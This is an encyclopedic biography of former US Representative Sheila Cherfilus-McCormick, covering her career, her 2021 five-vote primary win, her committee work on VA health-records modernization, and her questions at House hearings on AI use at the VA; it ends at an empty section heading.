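# Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick: from Florida health-care executive to US Representative

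## Education, the family home-care company and the elections she won

Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick (born January 25, 1979) is an American politician and health-care executive who represented Florida's 20th congressional district from January 2022 to April 2026. She was the first Haitian American Democrat in Congress and the second Haitian American, after Mia Love, a Utah Republican. Before entering the House, she was chief executive of Trinity Health Care Services, a home-care company her stepfather co-founded. She resigned on April 21, 2026, minutes before the bipartisan House Ethics Committee was due to consider recommending her expulsion. She has pleaded not guilty to federal charges over a disputed pandemic payment to Trinity.

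### Education and the transit job

The U.S. House of Representatives' biographical entry, *CHERFILUS-MCCORMICK, Sheila*, lists a bachelor of arts from Howard University in Washington, D.C., in 2001, attendance at the University of Maryland Global Campus from 2005 to 2007, and a law degree from St. Thomas University in Miami Gardens, Florida, in 2010. She studied political science and government at Howard, according to a speaker biography on VIPR's events site. She seems not to have earned a degree at Maryland, since a profile by VoyageMIA, a Miami website that features local people, mentions only "extensive coursework" toward a master's in business administration.

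In law school she interned for a private attorney, the town attorney's office in Surfside and the public defender in Miami, according to *Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick*, an entry in BlackPast, an online encyclopedia of Black history. BlackPast calls her an attorney, and VoyageMIA lists her as corporate counsel at Trinity from 2010. The House entry includes her law degree but gives her occupation only as health care executive.

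Sources differ on her job title at the New York City Transit Authority, which runs the city's subways and buses. VoyageMIA lists her as a project manager in the division for capital programs and environmental sustainability. Ballotpedia's *Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick*, part of an online encyclopedia of American elections, gives the title as assistant project manager. Neither gives years. BlackPast describes the job as brief and places it after a promotion at Trinity in 2002 and before her Maryland studies, which would put it between 2002 and 2005.

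### Trinity Health Care Services

Trinity provided care in patients' homes. According to VoyageMIA, it also taught families to care for their relatives and trained people for medical jobs. Her stepfather, Gabriel Smith, co-founded the company. Neither BlackPast nor VoyageMIA gives its founding year, revenue or staff size, so it is hard to judge how large a business she was running in the 2010s.

Summaries of her career commonly list her as Trinity's vice president for operations from 1999 to 2007 and later its chief executive. The 1999 start date is doubtful because she turned 20 that January and was an undergraduate in Washington, about a thousand miles from the company and two years from finishing her degree.

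BlackPast gives a more plausible sequence. She started at Trinity as an intern in 1999, while at Howard, and became operations manager in 2002. The transit job came next. She was vice president of operations during the Maryland years, 2005 to 2007, and became chief executive in 2010, the year she finished law school. If this is right, the common summary wrongly dates her vice presidency from the start of her internship.

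VoyageMIA's version is harder to reconcile with either. It places the transit job before she joined Trinity, but it also dates the start of her Trinity career to 1999. If both are literally true, she managed capital projects for New York's transit system at 20 or younger, before she had finished college. "Joining" may instead mean returning to the company in a permanent post after New York.

These profiles are not independent evidence. VoyageMIA's dates from her second run for Congress and ends with her campaign's website and email address. None of the accounts cites a payroll record, a corporate filing or anything from the transit authority. The best-supported date is 2010, for her promotion to chief executive. BlackPast and VoyageMIA agree on it, and it is consistent with the Associated Press' *State certifies Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick’s 5-vote primary win for House District 20 seat*,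 which described her as having held the post for more than a decade by November 2021. Her exact grade and dates in New York remain unconfirmed, as does any claim that she was a vice president before 2005.

The Well News' *FL-20*, a short profile of her as a member of Congress, credits Trinity with vaccinating more than 300,000 people during the pandemic and employing more than 1,000, in partnership with federal and state emergency agencies. Those numbers probably come from her, since the profile slips from the third person into phrases such as "our partnership" and "my center", which suggests that she or her staff wrote it. The speaker biography that VIPR carried after her reelection lists her degrees and committee posts but doesn't mention the company or any other job before Congress.

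### A safe seat and two defeats

Florida's 20th district, which takes in parts of Broward and Palm Beach counties, is so heavily Democratic that the party's nominee is all but certain to win. Joe Biden carried it by 55 points in 2020, according to Roll Call's *Former Hastings rival narrowly wins Democratic nod in Florida special election* (2021). Alcee Hastings, the Democrat who had held the seat since 1993, won his last term on the same day by 57 points. In 2018 he had faced only write-in opposition in the general election and took 99.9% of the vote. The Associated Press put the Democrats' advantage in registered voters at four to one, while Ramos (2022), in *Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick defeats Jason Mariner in race for District 20 Congressional seat*, put it at five to one.

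In such a district, the Democratic primary decides who wins the seat. Two Florida election rules mattered a good deal in 2021. Only a party's registered members can vote in its primary, and there is no runoff, so the candidate with the most votes wins the nomination, however small the share.

The table covers every contest from 2018 to 2022 in which voters could choose her, with vote totals from Ballotpedia.

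| Date | Contest | Her votes | Her share | Main opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 28, 2018 | Democratic primary | 18,697 | 26.2% | Alcee Hastings, 52,628 (won) |
| August 18, 2020 | Democratic primary | 27,831 | 30.7% | Alcee Hastings, 62,759 (won) |
| November 2, 2021 | Special Democratic primary | 11,662 | 23.76% | Dale Holness, 11,657 |
| January 11, 2022 | Special election | 44,707 | 79.0% | Jason Mariner (Republican), 10,966 |
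| August 23, 2022 | Democratic primary | 47,601 | 65.6% | Dale Holness, 20,783 |
| November 8, 2022 | General election | 136,215 | 72.3% | Drew-Montez Clark (Republican), 52,151 |

Her first two campaigns were small, with contributions of $39,545 for 2018 and $69,835 for 2020, according to Ballotpedia. She lost both races by a wide margin, although her vote grew by about half from the first to the second. Between the two races, VoyageMIA rounded her 2018 result up to "close to 30%". In 2020 she campaigned against Hastings on his health and on ethics questions about him.

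Dave Wasserman, who forecasts House races for the Cook Political Report, described her as a "gadfly candidate" in those two years. But in an interview for Jewish Insider's *Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick hopes the third time’s a charm in FL20* (2021), he pointed out that she had twice won about a quarter of the vote against an entrenched incumbent, and that the same share might be enough to win in a crowded field with no incumbent.

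### The special primary of 2021

Hastings died of pancreatic cancer on April 6, 2021, three months into his term. Florida had to hold a special election to fill his seat for the rest of the term. Governor Ron DeSantis set the party primaries for November 2, 2021 and the election for January 11, 2022, which left the district without a representative for nine months.

Eleven Democrats ran. Several already held office, including Broward County commissioners Dale Holness and Barbara Sharief and state senator Perry Thurston. Cherfilus-McCormick held no office and ran to the left of most of the other candidates. She supported Medicare for All, which would put every American on public health insurance, and the Green New Deal, a program of public spending on climate and jobs. Brand New Congress, a progressive group that had backed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Rashida Tlaib, endorsed her in June.

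On her campaign website, as reproduced by Ballotpedia, she also called for a $20 minimum wage, a path to citizenship for immigrants, the legalization and taxation of cannabis, and repeal of the Hyde Amendment, which bars federal money for most abortions. None of the site's eight headings dealt with technology or veterans, the subjects of a senior committee post she later held.

Her "People's Prosperity Plan", a payment of $1,000 a month, drew more attention than her other proposals. Accounts differ on who would have received it. Jewish Insider described it as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. Her website listed it under support for seniors, as money on top of their existing benefits. Ramos called the payments stimulus checks. The website did not say what the plan would cost or how it would be funded.

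Her views on Israel were closer to the party's mainstream than her endorsement by Brand New Congress might have suggested. She told Jewish Insider that she would have voted for $1 billion to resupply Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defense system, and she rejected the movement to boycott the country. She favored a two-state solution and more aid to Palestinians, and wanted Hamas excluded from any negotiations. Omari Hardy, a state representative competing for the same progressive voters, announced a few weeks before the election that he supported the boycott and opposed the Iron Dome funding.

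Money set her furthest apart from the other candidates. By October she had put $2.5 million of her own into the race, a campaign spokesperson told Jewish Insider, while Holness, who had raised the most from outside donors, was relying on $575,000. By mid-November she had lent the campaign more than $3.7 million, according to the Associated Press, which the campaign could repay to her from later contributions. The loans came to about $317 for each of the 11,662 votes she received. The alleged source of the money later became part of the federal case against her.

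Other sources give different figures for her spending. BlackPast's $2.3 million matches reports from the summer of 2021 but was soon out of date. Cook Political Report's *Florida FL-20 House 2022* (2022) says she put in $6 million of her own money to beat Holness. It gives no breakdown, and the figure is close to the $6.78 million that Ballotpedia records as her campaign's total contributions for the whole 2022 cycle, including that year's regular primary and general election. $3.7 million is the safer figure for her loans at the time of the special primary.

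Polls suggest that her advertising had some effect. She trailed Holness 6% to 17% in a July poll, then led him 15% to 14% in a late October poll that found about a third of voters undecided. Different firms ran the two polls, both for Democratic clients or causes, and each had a margin of error of four or five points, so the trend is only rough.

### Five votes

She led Holness by three votes after the first count. Florida law requires a machine recount when the margin is within half a percentage point, and Secretary of State Laurel Lee ordered one on November 4, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida's 20th Congressional District special election, 2022*. If the margin is still within a quarter of a point, a manual recount follows, in which election workers examine the ballots on which the machines recorded no valid choice.

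The county's official returns, *2021 Special Primary Election, U.S. House of Representatives District 20* (2021), show that the manual recount in Palm Beach County changed only one vote, raising Cherfilus-McCormick's total from 3,863 after the machine recount to 3,864. They also show that the number of ballots with no readable choice fell from 14 to 13.

Cherfilus-McCormick beat Holness in Palm Beach County by 3,864 votes to 1,014, a lead of 2,850. Subtracting these votes from the district totals shows that she lost Broward County, his home ground, by 10,643 to 7,798, a deficit of 2,845. Her overall margin was therefore five votes.

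Both candidates went to court. According to NBC Miami's *Cherfilus-McCormick Named Apparent Winner of District 20 Democratic Primary*, during the recount she sued the canvassing board, the local body that rules on disputed ballots, over three mail-in ballots that she said had arrived after the legal deadline. Holness objected that the Broward board had thrown out twelve ballots from military voters overseas, enough to reverse the result if most of them had been votes for him. The state certified her victory on November 16.

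Two weeks later Holness asked a Broward court to overturn the result. He claimed that she had failed to file proper financial paperwork and had bribed voters by promising them $1,000 a month. Her lawyers answered that candidates promise material benefits all the time, and cited the old Republican slogan about a chicken in every pot. No judge took up the case.

Cherfilus-McCormick won the special Democratic primary with 11,662 of the 49,082 votes cast (23.76%), five more than Holness, who received 11,657 (23.75%). The other nine candidates shared 25,763 votes, more than the two leaders combined. In October, Wasserman had told Jewish Insider that a candidate who outspent all the others put together could win with less than 25%.

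She also received fewer votes than in either of her defeats, and well under half of her 2020 total. Turnout was very low, at 16.25% of registered voters in Broward, according to the county's *Special Primary Election* returns. The $3.7 million surely helped her, but with a margin this thin almost any advantage could have decided the outcome, including her name recognition from two earlier races, her strength in Palm Beach County, or the way the officeholders divided the rest of the vote. It is not possible to tell from the returns how much each of these mattered.

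### From the special election to an empty ballot

Cherfilus-McCormick won the special election on January 11, 2022, as the district's history suggested she would. She received 44,707 of 56,617 votes (78.96%) against Jason Mariner, a Republican businessman, and three minor candidates on the ballot. BlackPast gives her share as 78%. The House dates her service from the day of the election, and Ballotpedia dates it from January 18, when she took office.

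She had won only the last year of Hastings's term, so she had to defend the seat almost at once. Holness ran against her again in August. This time the only other candidate was state representative Anika Omphroy, and Florida Politics' *South Florida’s CD 20 contest features rematch and a new contender* predicted a far larger electorate than the roughly 49,000 who had voted in November. About 72,600 Democrats voted. Holness received some 9,000 more votes than in November, but her total quadrupled and she won by 37 points. This is better evidence of her support among the district's Democrats than the special primary was, though by then she had the advantages of incumbency.

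In November 2022 she won 72.3% of the vote, beating Republican Drew-Montez Clark by 136,215 votes to 52,151. The district had been redrawn but was no less safe for Democrats. Cook rated it D+25, meaning roughly 25 points more Democratic than the country. Biden would have won 75.9% of the 2020 vote within the new boundaries, a few points more than her share, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida's 20th Congressional District election, 2024*.

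In 2024 nobody in either party filed to run against her. Florida leaves unopposed candidates off the ballot, so she won a second full term without a vote. This was a last-minute surprise, according to the South Florida Sun Sentinel's *'World on fire'*, because a celebrity had threatened to challenge her but never entered the race. "It feels great, and (is) a big relief," she told the newspaper. The new term was to run until January 2027, but she resigned with more than eight months left. She lost the 2026 Democratic primary in a redrawn district.

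## Her committee seats in Congress

Cherfilus-McCormick sat on four House committees in a little over four years, and Veterans' Affairs was the only one she kept throughout. AI became part of her work through its Technology Modernization subcommittee, where she was the senior Democrat for two years.

### Assignments by Congress

She joined the House in the second year of the two-year 117th Congress. House Democrats first put her on the Education and Labor and Veterans' Affairs committees, according to the Office of Nancy Pelosi's *Pelosi Announces Committee Assignments for Congresswoman Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick* (2022). The U.S. House of Representatives also lists her on Transportation and Infrastructure for that Congress. She presumably joined that committee later, since it isn't in Pelosi's February announcement.

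In the 118th Congress, with Republicans in the majority, she left the Education and Labor Committee and the Transportation Committee and joined Foreign Affairs. Mark Takano of California, the senior Democrat on Veterans' Affairs, announced her as ranking member of its Technology Modernization subcommittee on February 1, 2023. He also gave her a seat on Oversight and Investigations (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs Democrats, *Ranking Member Takano Announces Vice Ranking Member and Subcommittee Assignments*, 2023). She was new to the technology panel. Takano said he chose her for her "strong experience in healthcare operations", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

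Nikki Budzinski of Illinois replaced her as ranking member in the 119th Congress, and Cherfilus-McCormick stayed on as an ordinary member. This was not obviously a demotion, because in January 2025 she became ranking member of the Foreign Affairs subcommittee on the Middle East and North Africa, according to her office's *Congresswoman Cherfilus-McCormick Named Ranking Member of Middle East and North Africa Subcommittee* (2025). LegisLetter's *Representative Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick, Democratic from Florida*, an unofficial directory entry, also lists her on the Africa subcommittee of Foreign Affairs and the Health subcommittee of Veterans' Affairs.

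| Congress | Veterans' Affairs | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| 117th (from January 2022) | Member | Education and Labor; Transportation and Infrastructure |
| 118th (2023–24) | Technology Modernization (ranking member); Oversight and Investigations | Foreign Affairs |
| 119th (2025 to April 2026) | Technology Modernization; Health | Foreign Affairs: Middle East and North Africa (ranking member until November 2025); Africa |

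She held the Foreign Affairs post for ten months. After a federal grand jury indicted her in November 2025, she took leave from the post under House Democratic Caucus rules, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *Statement on Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick* (2025). The leave was to last while the case continued, but she resigned from the House without returning to the post. Brad Sherman of California took over because he was next in seniority, as Punchbowl News' *Sherman takes open HFAC subcommittee gavel* reported. Jared Moskowitz, another Florida Democrat, has succeeded him, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats.

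She kept her committee seats after losing the leadership post. The House lists her on both committees for the 119th Congress, and the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Ready, Set, Go-Live* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on December 15, 2025, still includes her on the technology subcommittee's roster. She was absent that day, but this is weak evidence of the indictment's effect, since she had also missed the subcommittee's first hearing of that Congress, nine months before the charges.

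### What a ranking member can do

A ranking member leads the minority party's side of a committee or subcommittee. The job is prominent at hearings but carries almost no power to compel anyone. Under the *Committee Rules of Procedure for the 118th Congress* (2023) of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, the chair questions witnesses first and the ranking member second, normally for five minutes each. The full committee's chair must consult its ranking member before ordering depositions (sworn interviews outside a hearing) but does not need the ranking member's consent.

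Subcommittee chairs set hearing dates. A subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, requires a majority vote, which the minority cannot win alone. The minority's main right is to call witnesses for at least one day of a hearing, if most of its members ask before the hearing ends. Cherfilus-McCormick and Greg Landsman of Ohio were the only Democrats on the subcommittee, so both would have had to ask. The House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Committee Rules of Procedure for the 119th Congress* (2025) kept these limits.

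A ranking member gets things done mostly by persuading the chair. Cherfilus-McCormick did this at least once. In February 2024, the subcommittee held a hearing on pharmacy software, and its Republican chairman, Matt Rosendale of Montana, thanked her for proposing it. Three months earlier, Oracle, which supplies the VA's new health-records system, sent nobody to a hearing on the system's reliability. She complained about the company's absence but could not make it attend.

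Her successor faced the same obstacle on a larger scale. In September 2026, after Oracle had refused to appear, Republicans on the full House Committee on Veterans' Affairs backed a subpoena that Democrats had wanted for months, according to the committee Democrats' release *After Trying to Shield Oracle, House Republicans Cave and Back Democrats' Subpoena* (2026). The release gives a partisan account of Republican motives, but it shows that the Democrats needed Republican votes.

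### A five-member subcommittee

The Veterans' Affairs Committee created the Technology Modernization Subcommittee in July 2018 to oversee the VA's new health-records system and its other large computer projects, as MeriTalk's *House VA Panel Establishes Technology Modernization Subcommittee* (2018) reported. In both Congresses in which Cherfilus-McCormick served on it, the subcommittee had three Republicans and two Democrats. It needs only two members present to take testimony, and only three of the five came to the pharmacy hearing.

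The committee's rules give the subcommittee "oversight and investigative jurisdiction" over the VA's technology programs, including its Office of Information and Technology, cybersecurity and data management. AI tools at the VA plainly fall under information technology, though the rules do not mention AI. The subcommittee held a hearing on AI in January 2024.

Cherfilus-McCormick led her party on the subcommittee that examined the VA's technology. That subcommittee does not handle legislation. The rules assign bills on the VA's information technology to the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, where she also sat in 2023 and 2024 but did not lead her party.

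Other subcommittees could take up AI too. On the morning of the pharmacy hearing, the Health subcommittee held its first hearing devoted to AI, published as *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025). Cherfilus-McCormick was not yet a member of that panel and did not attend. Committee rules would have let her sit in without a vote, as Rosendale, who wasn't a member either, did.

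### The health-records project

The subcommittee spent most of its time on the replacement of VistA, the electronic health records system the VA had used for about 40 years. Daniel McCune, a VA software official, explained the case for replacing it at a March 2023 hearing (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Veterans Health Information Systems and Technology Architecture (VistA)*, 2023). VistA existed in 133 versions, each adapted to local needs. Its programming language was so old that few people still knew it, and about 70% of the VA's own programmers in that language were eligible to retire.

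In 2018 the VA chose a commercial system made by Cerner, which Oracle later bought. The new system went into use in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020 and then at four more medical centers. Staff complained about it from the start. Rosendale cited a survey in which 78% of users said the new system did not help them deliver high-quality care, whereas 64% said VistA did. McCune replied that some of the gap was due to users' familiarity with the old system.

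At that hearing, one of her first as ranking member, Cherfilus-McCormick said that VistA had to be replaced but that the VA must maintain and improve it until the replacement was fully in place. She pointed to the nearly 20 years and more than $1.7 billion spent on failed attempts to modernize it. She also cited her years as a health-care executive and asked how long it would take to standardize records across all 133 versions of VistA. McCune said that the VA had not done that analysis.

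In April 2023 the VA stopped introducing the system at new hospitals, with one exception, while it worked on the problems. Cherfilus-McCormick supported this "reset" and cosponsored a bill by Takano to put conditions on the program, but she did not want to abandon it. Rosendale later called the effort to transform the pharmacy software "insanity", while she said she was "still optimistic that there is a path to success". They agreed on most of the system's faults and differed mainly on whether Oracle and the VA could still repair it.

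At a hearing on outages in November 2023, Cherfilus-McCormick called a working records system "the minimum requirement", according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2024). The VA testified that it had gone 185 days without a complete outage, but that Oracle had met its target for time free of significant problems in only four of the previous ten months. She said the official figures did not match what staff were telling the committee. She also objected to Oracle installing updates in the middle of the workday, when a fault would disrupt the most people.

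The pharmacy hearing, published as the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2025), dealt with a more dangerous fault. When a veteran filled a prescription at a hospital using the new system, the software sent a record of it, with a code identifying the drug, to a shared database. If the veteran later went to a hospital still using VistA, VistA checked that database for harmful interactions between the old drug and a new one. Some of the records were wrong, duplicated or missing, so a doctor could be wrongly led to believe that the drugs were safe together.

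About 250,000 veterans had prescriptions or allergies recorded in the new system by September 2023 and could be at risk if they visited a hospital using VistA. The VA's Neil Evans testified that the department had found no case of harm from a missed drug interaction. But the VA's inspector general had documented a veteran who waited days for a critical medication because of the faulty data.

Cherfilus-McCormick asked Mike Sicilia, an Oracle executive, why nobody had caught the error in testing, and he wasn't sure. She then asked whether the VA should have to pay "to fix things that Oracle broke". Sicilia doubted that Oracle had broken anything, because the fault involved several connected systems, some outside the company's control. He said that Oracle repaired defects covered by its contract at its own expense, and offered to reply in writing about this one. Her question exposed a gap in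 accountability, but the hearing did not settle who should pay.

She also said she was "extremely concerned" about the one exception to the reset, a hospital in North Chicago that the VA runs jointly with the Defense Department. The VA planned to switch it to the new system the following month. The hospital's pharmacy leaders had told visiting committee staff in December that nothing seemed to have changed. The launch went ahead after Evans answered that the pause had let the VA concentrate on this hospital, and that the hospital would benefit from the Defense Department's experience with the same software.

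She blamed the VA as well as Oracle. In 2023 she said the VA's health service was partly at fault for never creating a standard record. Two years later, when the VA announced progress toward launches at 13 more facilities, she attributed "half of the issues" to how the department worked with its vendors and to a lack of standard procedures (Costeines, 2025, *Cherfilus-McCormick Criticizes Progress of VA's Electronic Health Record Program*).

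By July 2025 she was introducing herself as the subcommittee's "former ranking member". At a hearing that month, recorded in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *VA Office of Information and Technology Organizational Structure and Priorities* (2025), she asked how the office would repair morale and keep its staff, more than 1,100 of whom had joined programs for early retirement or resignation. She also asked why its chief information security officer was absent when that official would be held accountable for security during the reorganization. Eddie Pool, the acting head of the office, said he could not speak to the absence.

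The records project was still unfinished when she left Congress. Its estimated cost had risen from $10 billion in 2018 to about $37 billion by the December 2025 hearing, and the VA expected to finish as early as 2031. The transcripts show that she pressed the VA and Oracle on specific failures, but they don't clearly show that her questions changed the schedule or the contract, and she failed to stop the decision she most openly opposed.

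### The House AI task force

Five days after the pharmacy hearing, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries created a separate body, the Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, to consider AI policy as a whole. Each appointed 12 members, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The task force was to consult the relevant committees and produce a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals.

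Cherfilus-McCormick is not on the official list of members of the House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, dated February 20, 2024. The McCormick listed is Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican. She did not join later either, as *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, issued by the Office of Hakeem Jeffries that December, gives the same 24 names.

Her absence was not unusual, since the task force included none of the five members of the Technology Modernization Subcommittee and no Democrat from the full Veterans' Affairs Committee. The committee's only member on the task force was Scott Franklin, one of four Florida Republicans Johnson appointed. Another of the four was Laurel Lee, who as Florida's secretary of state had ordered the recount in Cherfilus-McCormick's 2021 primary.

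The rosters are good evidence of her formal responsibilities, which included overseeing the VA's technology but not writing the House's report on AI. They don't reliably indicate interest, expertise or influence, because a member can neglect a subject that her committee covers, or work on a subject outside it through bills, letters and private meetings.

Members can also join caucuses, which are informal groups organized around a shared interest. VIPR lists her in the Democratic Women's Caucus, the Congressional Black Caucus, and the Haitian and Caribbean caucuses, and HealthyWomen's *Rep. Sheila Cherfilus-Mccormick* describes her as a co-chair of the Haiti Caucus. There is no evidence that she belonged to an AI caucus or working group. Neither biography mentions one, though such biographies may omit some memberships.

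## What she said and asked about AI

Most of what Cherfilus-McCormick is known to have said about AI comes from two hearings of the Technology Modernization Subcommittee. At the first, on January 29, 2024, she led the Democrats, gave opening and closing statements, and had three rounds of questions. At the second, in September 2025, she was an ordinary member and had one round. She supported the VA's use of AI but worried about biased software and the poor state of the department's records.

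### The VA's AI and its data

The VA set up a National Artificial Intelligence Institute in 2019 and published an AI strategy in 2021. By the first hearing, published as the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025), VA doctors were using GI Genius, a system that points out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Charles Worthington, the VA's chief technology officer and chief AI officer, said in written testimony that GI Genius halved the number of growths doctors missed. The VA also had software that searched medical notes for signs of suicide risk, and its researchers were using patients' genetic data to predict the results of surgery.

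In July 2023 the department adopted a Trustworthy AI framework with six principles. Each AI system had to serve a clear purpose, work well without causing harm, protect private data, treat people fairly, be explainable, and have someone who monitored it and answered for its results. Gil Alterovitz, the institute's director, testified that staff asked a series of questions about each project to judge whether it was consistent with the principles. If it wasn't, they could draw up a plan to make it comply. An AI system also needed the same security approval as any other software before going into regular use with veterans' data. Rosendale, the subcommittee's chairman, asked whether anyone had ever rejected a proposed use of AI, and did not get a yes-or-no answer.

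Privacy dominated the hearing because the VA held so much sensitive information, more than 1.1 billion gigabytes. The department had over 10 billion medical images and the world's largest genetic database tied to medical records. Thousands of contractors and partner companies had access to veterans' data. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, cited a warning in the hearing's briefing papers that AI developers had used up the available data and now needed nonpublic data.

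Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican and physician, gave LAION, a data set used to train AI, as an example of what could go wrong. It contained images from patients' medical records, included without their permission. She asked whether the VA used it, and the witnesses didn't know. Worthington said that the VA generally built its models inside its own systems and that its contracts restricted what vendors could do with the data.

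### Her case for gradual adoption

Cherfilus-McCormick said in her opening statement that the VA had reported at least seven data breaches, affecting over 4,000 veterans, in the almost two years since the subcommittee's last privacy hearing. The number of veterans affected was probably much higher, since Miller-Meeks cited a single breach in late 2023 that affected nearly 50,000. Neither gave a source for her figure.

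The breaches discussed that day were mostly ordinary mistakes and had little to do with AI. In one, a VA medical center in Clarksburg, West Virginia, mailed 700 veterans letters that had their Social Security numbers where the ZIP codes should have been.

She still wanted the VA to use AI, arguing that avoiding new technology in the name of protecting veterans would make the department "less responsive, outdated and at times less transparent". She called for "gradual and intentional growth", planned with staff and patients, and steady oversight by Congress so that AI would turn out better than the VA's earlier computer projects.

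She also treated AI as a bipartisan issue, saying that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI built on guidance from the Trump administration.

### Bias, records and the people using the software

Her first questions were about privacy, and the answers were general. Worthington said that most of the VA's existing rules would apply to AI as they do to other software. Stephania Griffin, who directed the privacy office of the VA's health service, said that federal privacy law was the same for every technology. Cherfilus-McCormick had also asked whether AI might help prevent breaches, but Griffin did not address that.

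She then asked how the VA would prevent bias against minority veterans. AI models learn from past records, so they can be less accurate for groups that appear rarely or inaccurately in those records. Worthington said the key was to understand a model's training data and what it produced from a given input, and that the VA's reviewers looked for bias in each project.

In a follow-up, she said the VA had long struggled to collect data on veterans' race, ethnicity and LGBT+ identity, and asked how it was making up for the gaps. If the VA doesn't know which patients belong to a group, it can't easily check whether an AI model works for that group. Worthington said that researchers had to bear in mind the limits of the VA's data, and that he might have to answer part of the question later in writing.

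Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was the only witness from outside the VA. Cherfilus-McCormick asked her what problems to expect if the VA failed to deal with bias. Tews recommended openness and using only the data a task required, and noted that medicine had often overlooked women, but did not describe a specific danger to veterans.

In her second round, Cherfilus-McCormick asked about the quality of the VA's health records, most of which did not follow standard definitions. An AI model trained on one hospital's records may therefore misread another's. Worthington said that none of the witnesses was an expert on the records program, and that any model would need a lot of testing with both the old and new systems. He did not know how the variations affected AI's results. Alterovitz added that data could be lost in moving from one system to another.

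Her staff had recently visited a site where the VA used automated decision support software to help process benefits claims, and employees there had mixed views of its usefulness. She asked how the VA was collecting opinions from users of such tools. Worthington, who did not know the program, spoke about the need to train staff and explain the software to them.

Later in the round she asked again whether there was any process for collecting feedback. He mentioned a general system for employee feedback and offered to reply in writing. She then made her most specific request of the day, saying she wanted to see an implementation plan if no such process existed, because officials often talked about getting feedback and never got it.

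She also asked how the VA knew its models worked. Worthington said it compared their output with what they should produce. When she asked how the VA measured how often they fell short, he deferred the answer.

The third round covered governance and hiring. The VA was still forming an AI governance committee, which Worthington and the deputy secretary would chair. Worthington said it would favor projects that served the department's main priorities, such as mental health and reducing clinician burnout. She asked how the VA would hire AI experts if Congress kept failing to pass a long-term budget, and he said it would have to move existing staff around. He most wanted an easier way for such experts to enter government.

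Her last two questions were about a proposal to close inactive computer accounts after 30 days instead of 90. Universities that train students at VA hospitals feared the students would be locked out between rotations. Worthington put off answering both questions.

In all, he put off at least part of his answer to five of her questions, and Griffin offered more detail on a sixth. This was partly because the VA had sent technology, research and privacy officials but nobody from its benefits administration. The published hearing contains no written answers to these questions and no plan for staff feedback, though the VA may have sent them to the committee separately.

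### Rosendale, Self and her closing remarks

Rosendale's main concern was whether veterans knew AI was being used on their information. Griffin said the VA gave no specific notice, and Alterovitz confirmed it had no consistent process for telling patients. The VA was testing "model cards", short explanations of an AI tool for patients and doctors. Rosendale said disclosure had to become a top priority, but Cherfilus-McCormick did not raise the issue.

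He was also more worried than she was about civil liberties. He feared that software looking for suicide risk could lead to limits on veterans' freedoms, including gun ownership, and asked how often it raised false alarms. Alterovitz said a person always reviewed the results but gave no error rate.

Rosendale (2024), in *Chairman Rosendale Delivers Opening Remarks at Oversight Hearing*, complained that AI companies wanted Congress to focus on "speculative, civilizational threats" instead of practical problems. Cherfilus-McCormick neither agreed nor disagreed, but her questions were all about practical problems.

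Self asked what happens to contractors that release veterans' data. John Oswalt, a deputy chief information officer at the VA, said he had seen the government cancel contracts and the worst cases would probably go to the inspector general. Self called this unsatisfactory and asked for severe penalties in the contracts. He later brought up companies that had apparently profited from veterans' information through Lighthouse, a VA partnership program. The VA had removed them from the program, but he thought that was too weak a deterrent.

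Cherfilus-McCormick had not covered the same subject in her questions, but she raised it in her closing statement, saying that no one, whether the VA or its vendors, should be "monetizing that data for personal gain". She was excited about AI's potential to improve care and reduce paperwork, but she called deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people made with AI) unacceptable. She did not propose a law against them. She said the hearing was only the start of the subcommittee's oversight of AI.

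FedScoop's news report on the hearing, *House Republicans scrutinize VA for lack of AI disclosures, inadequate contractor sanctions*, focused on Rosendale and Self and did not mention her. Both had made demands that were easy to report, while many of her questions were so broad that the witnesses could answer in generalities.

### Conflicting counts of AI projects

Self also challenged the VA's inventory of AI use cases. Federal law requires agencies to keep such a list of the tasks for which they develop, buy or use AI. Self said the VA had given the subcommittee a list of 128 use cases and the Senate a list of 300, and had described 21 as at an advanced stage. The 21 could be part of the 128, but the gap between 128 and 300 is harder to explain. Worthington called the inventory "a work in progress" and said it had grown over time.

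Seven weeks before the hearing, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the VA's inventory lacked some required information and contained errors. It recommended that the VA correct them, but no one mentioned this at the hearing. The VA had still not carried out the recommendation by September 2025, according to *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), the GAO's testimony for the subcommittee's second AI hearing. Harris warned that the department could be making decisions about AI based on faulty data.

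The VA gave its own new total at that hearing, published as the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but the counts still differed.

| Use cases | What the number covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | List sent to the subcommittee for the January 2024 hearing | Self, citing the VA |
| 300 | List sent to the Senate | Self, citing the VA |
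| 21 | Use cases at an advanced stage | Self, citing the VA |
| 40 | Total for 2023 | GAO, citing the VA |
| 229 | Total for 2024 | GAO, citing the VA |
| 227 | Total for 2024 | VA |

The VA said its 2024 total was nearly 100 higher than the year before. This fits the 2023 figure of 128 that Self had quoted, but not the GAO's figure of 40. The VA's use of AI grew by about three quarters in a year if Self's figure is right, or almost sixfold if the GAO's is.

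### The September 2025 hearing

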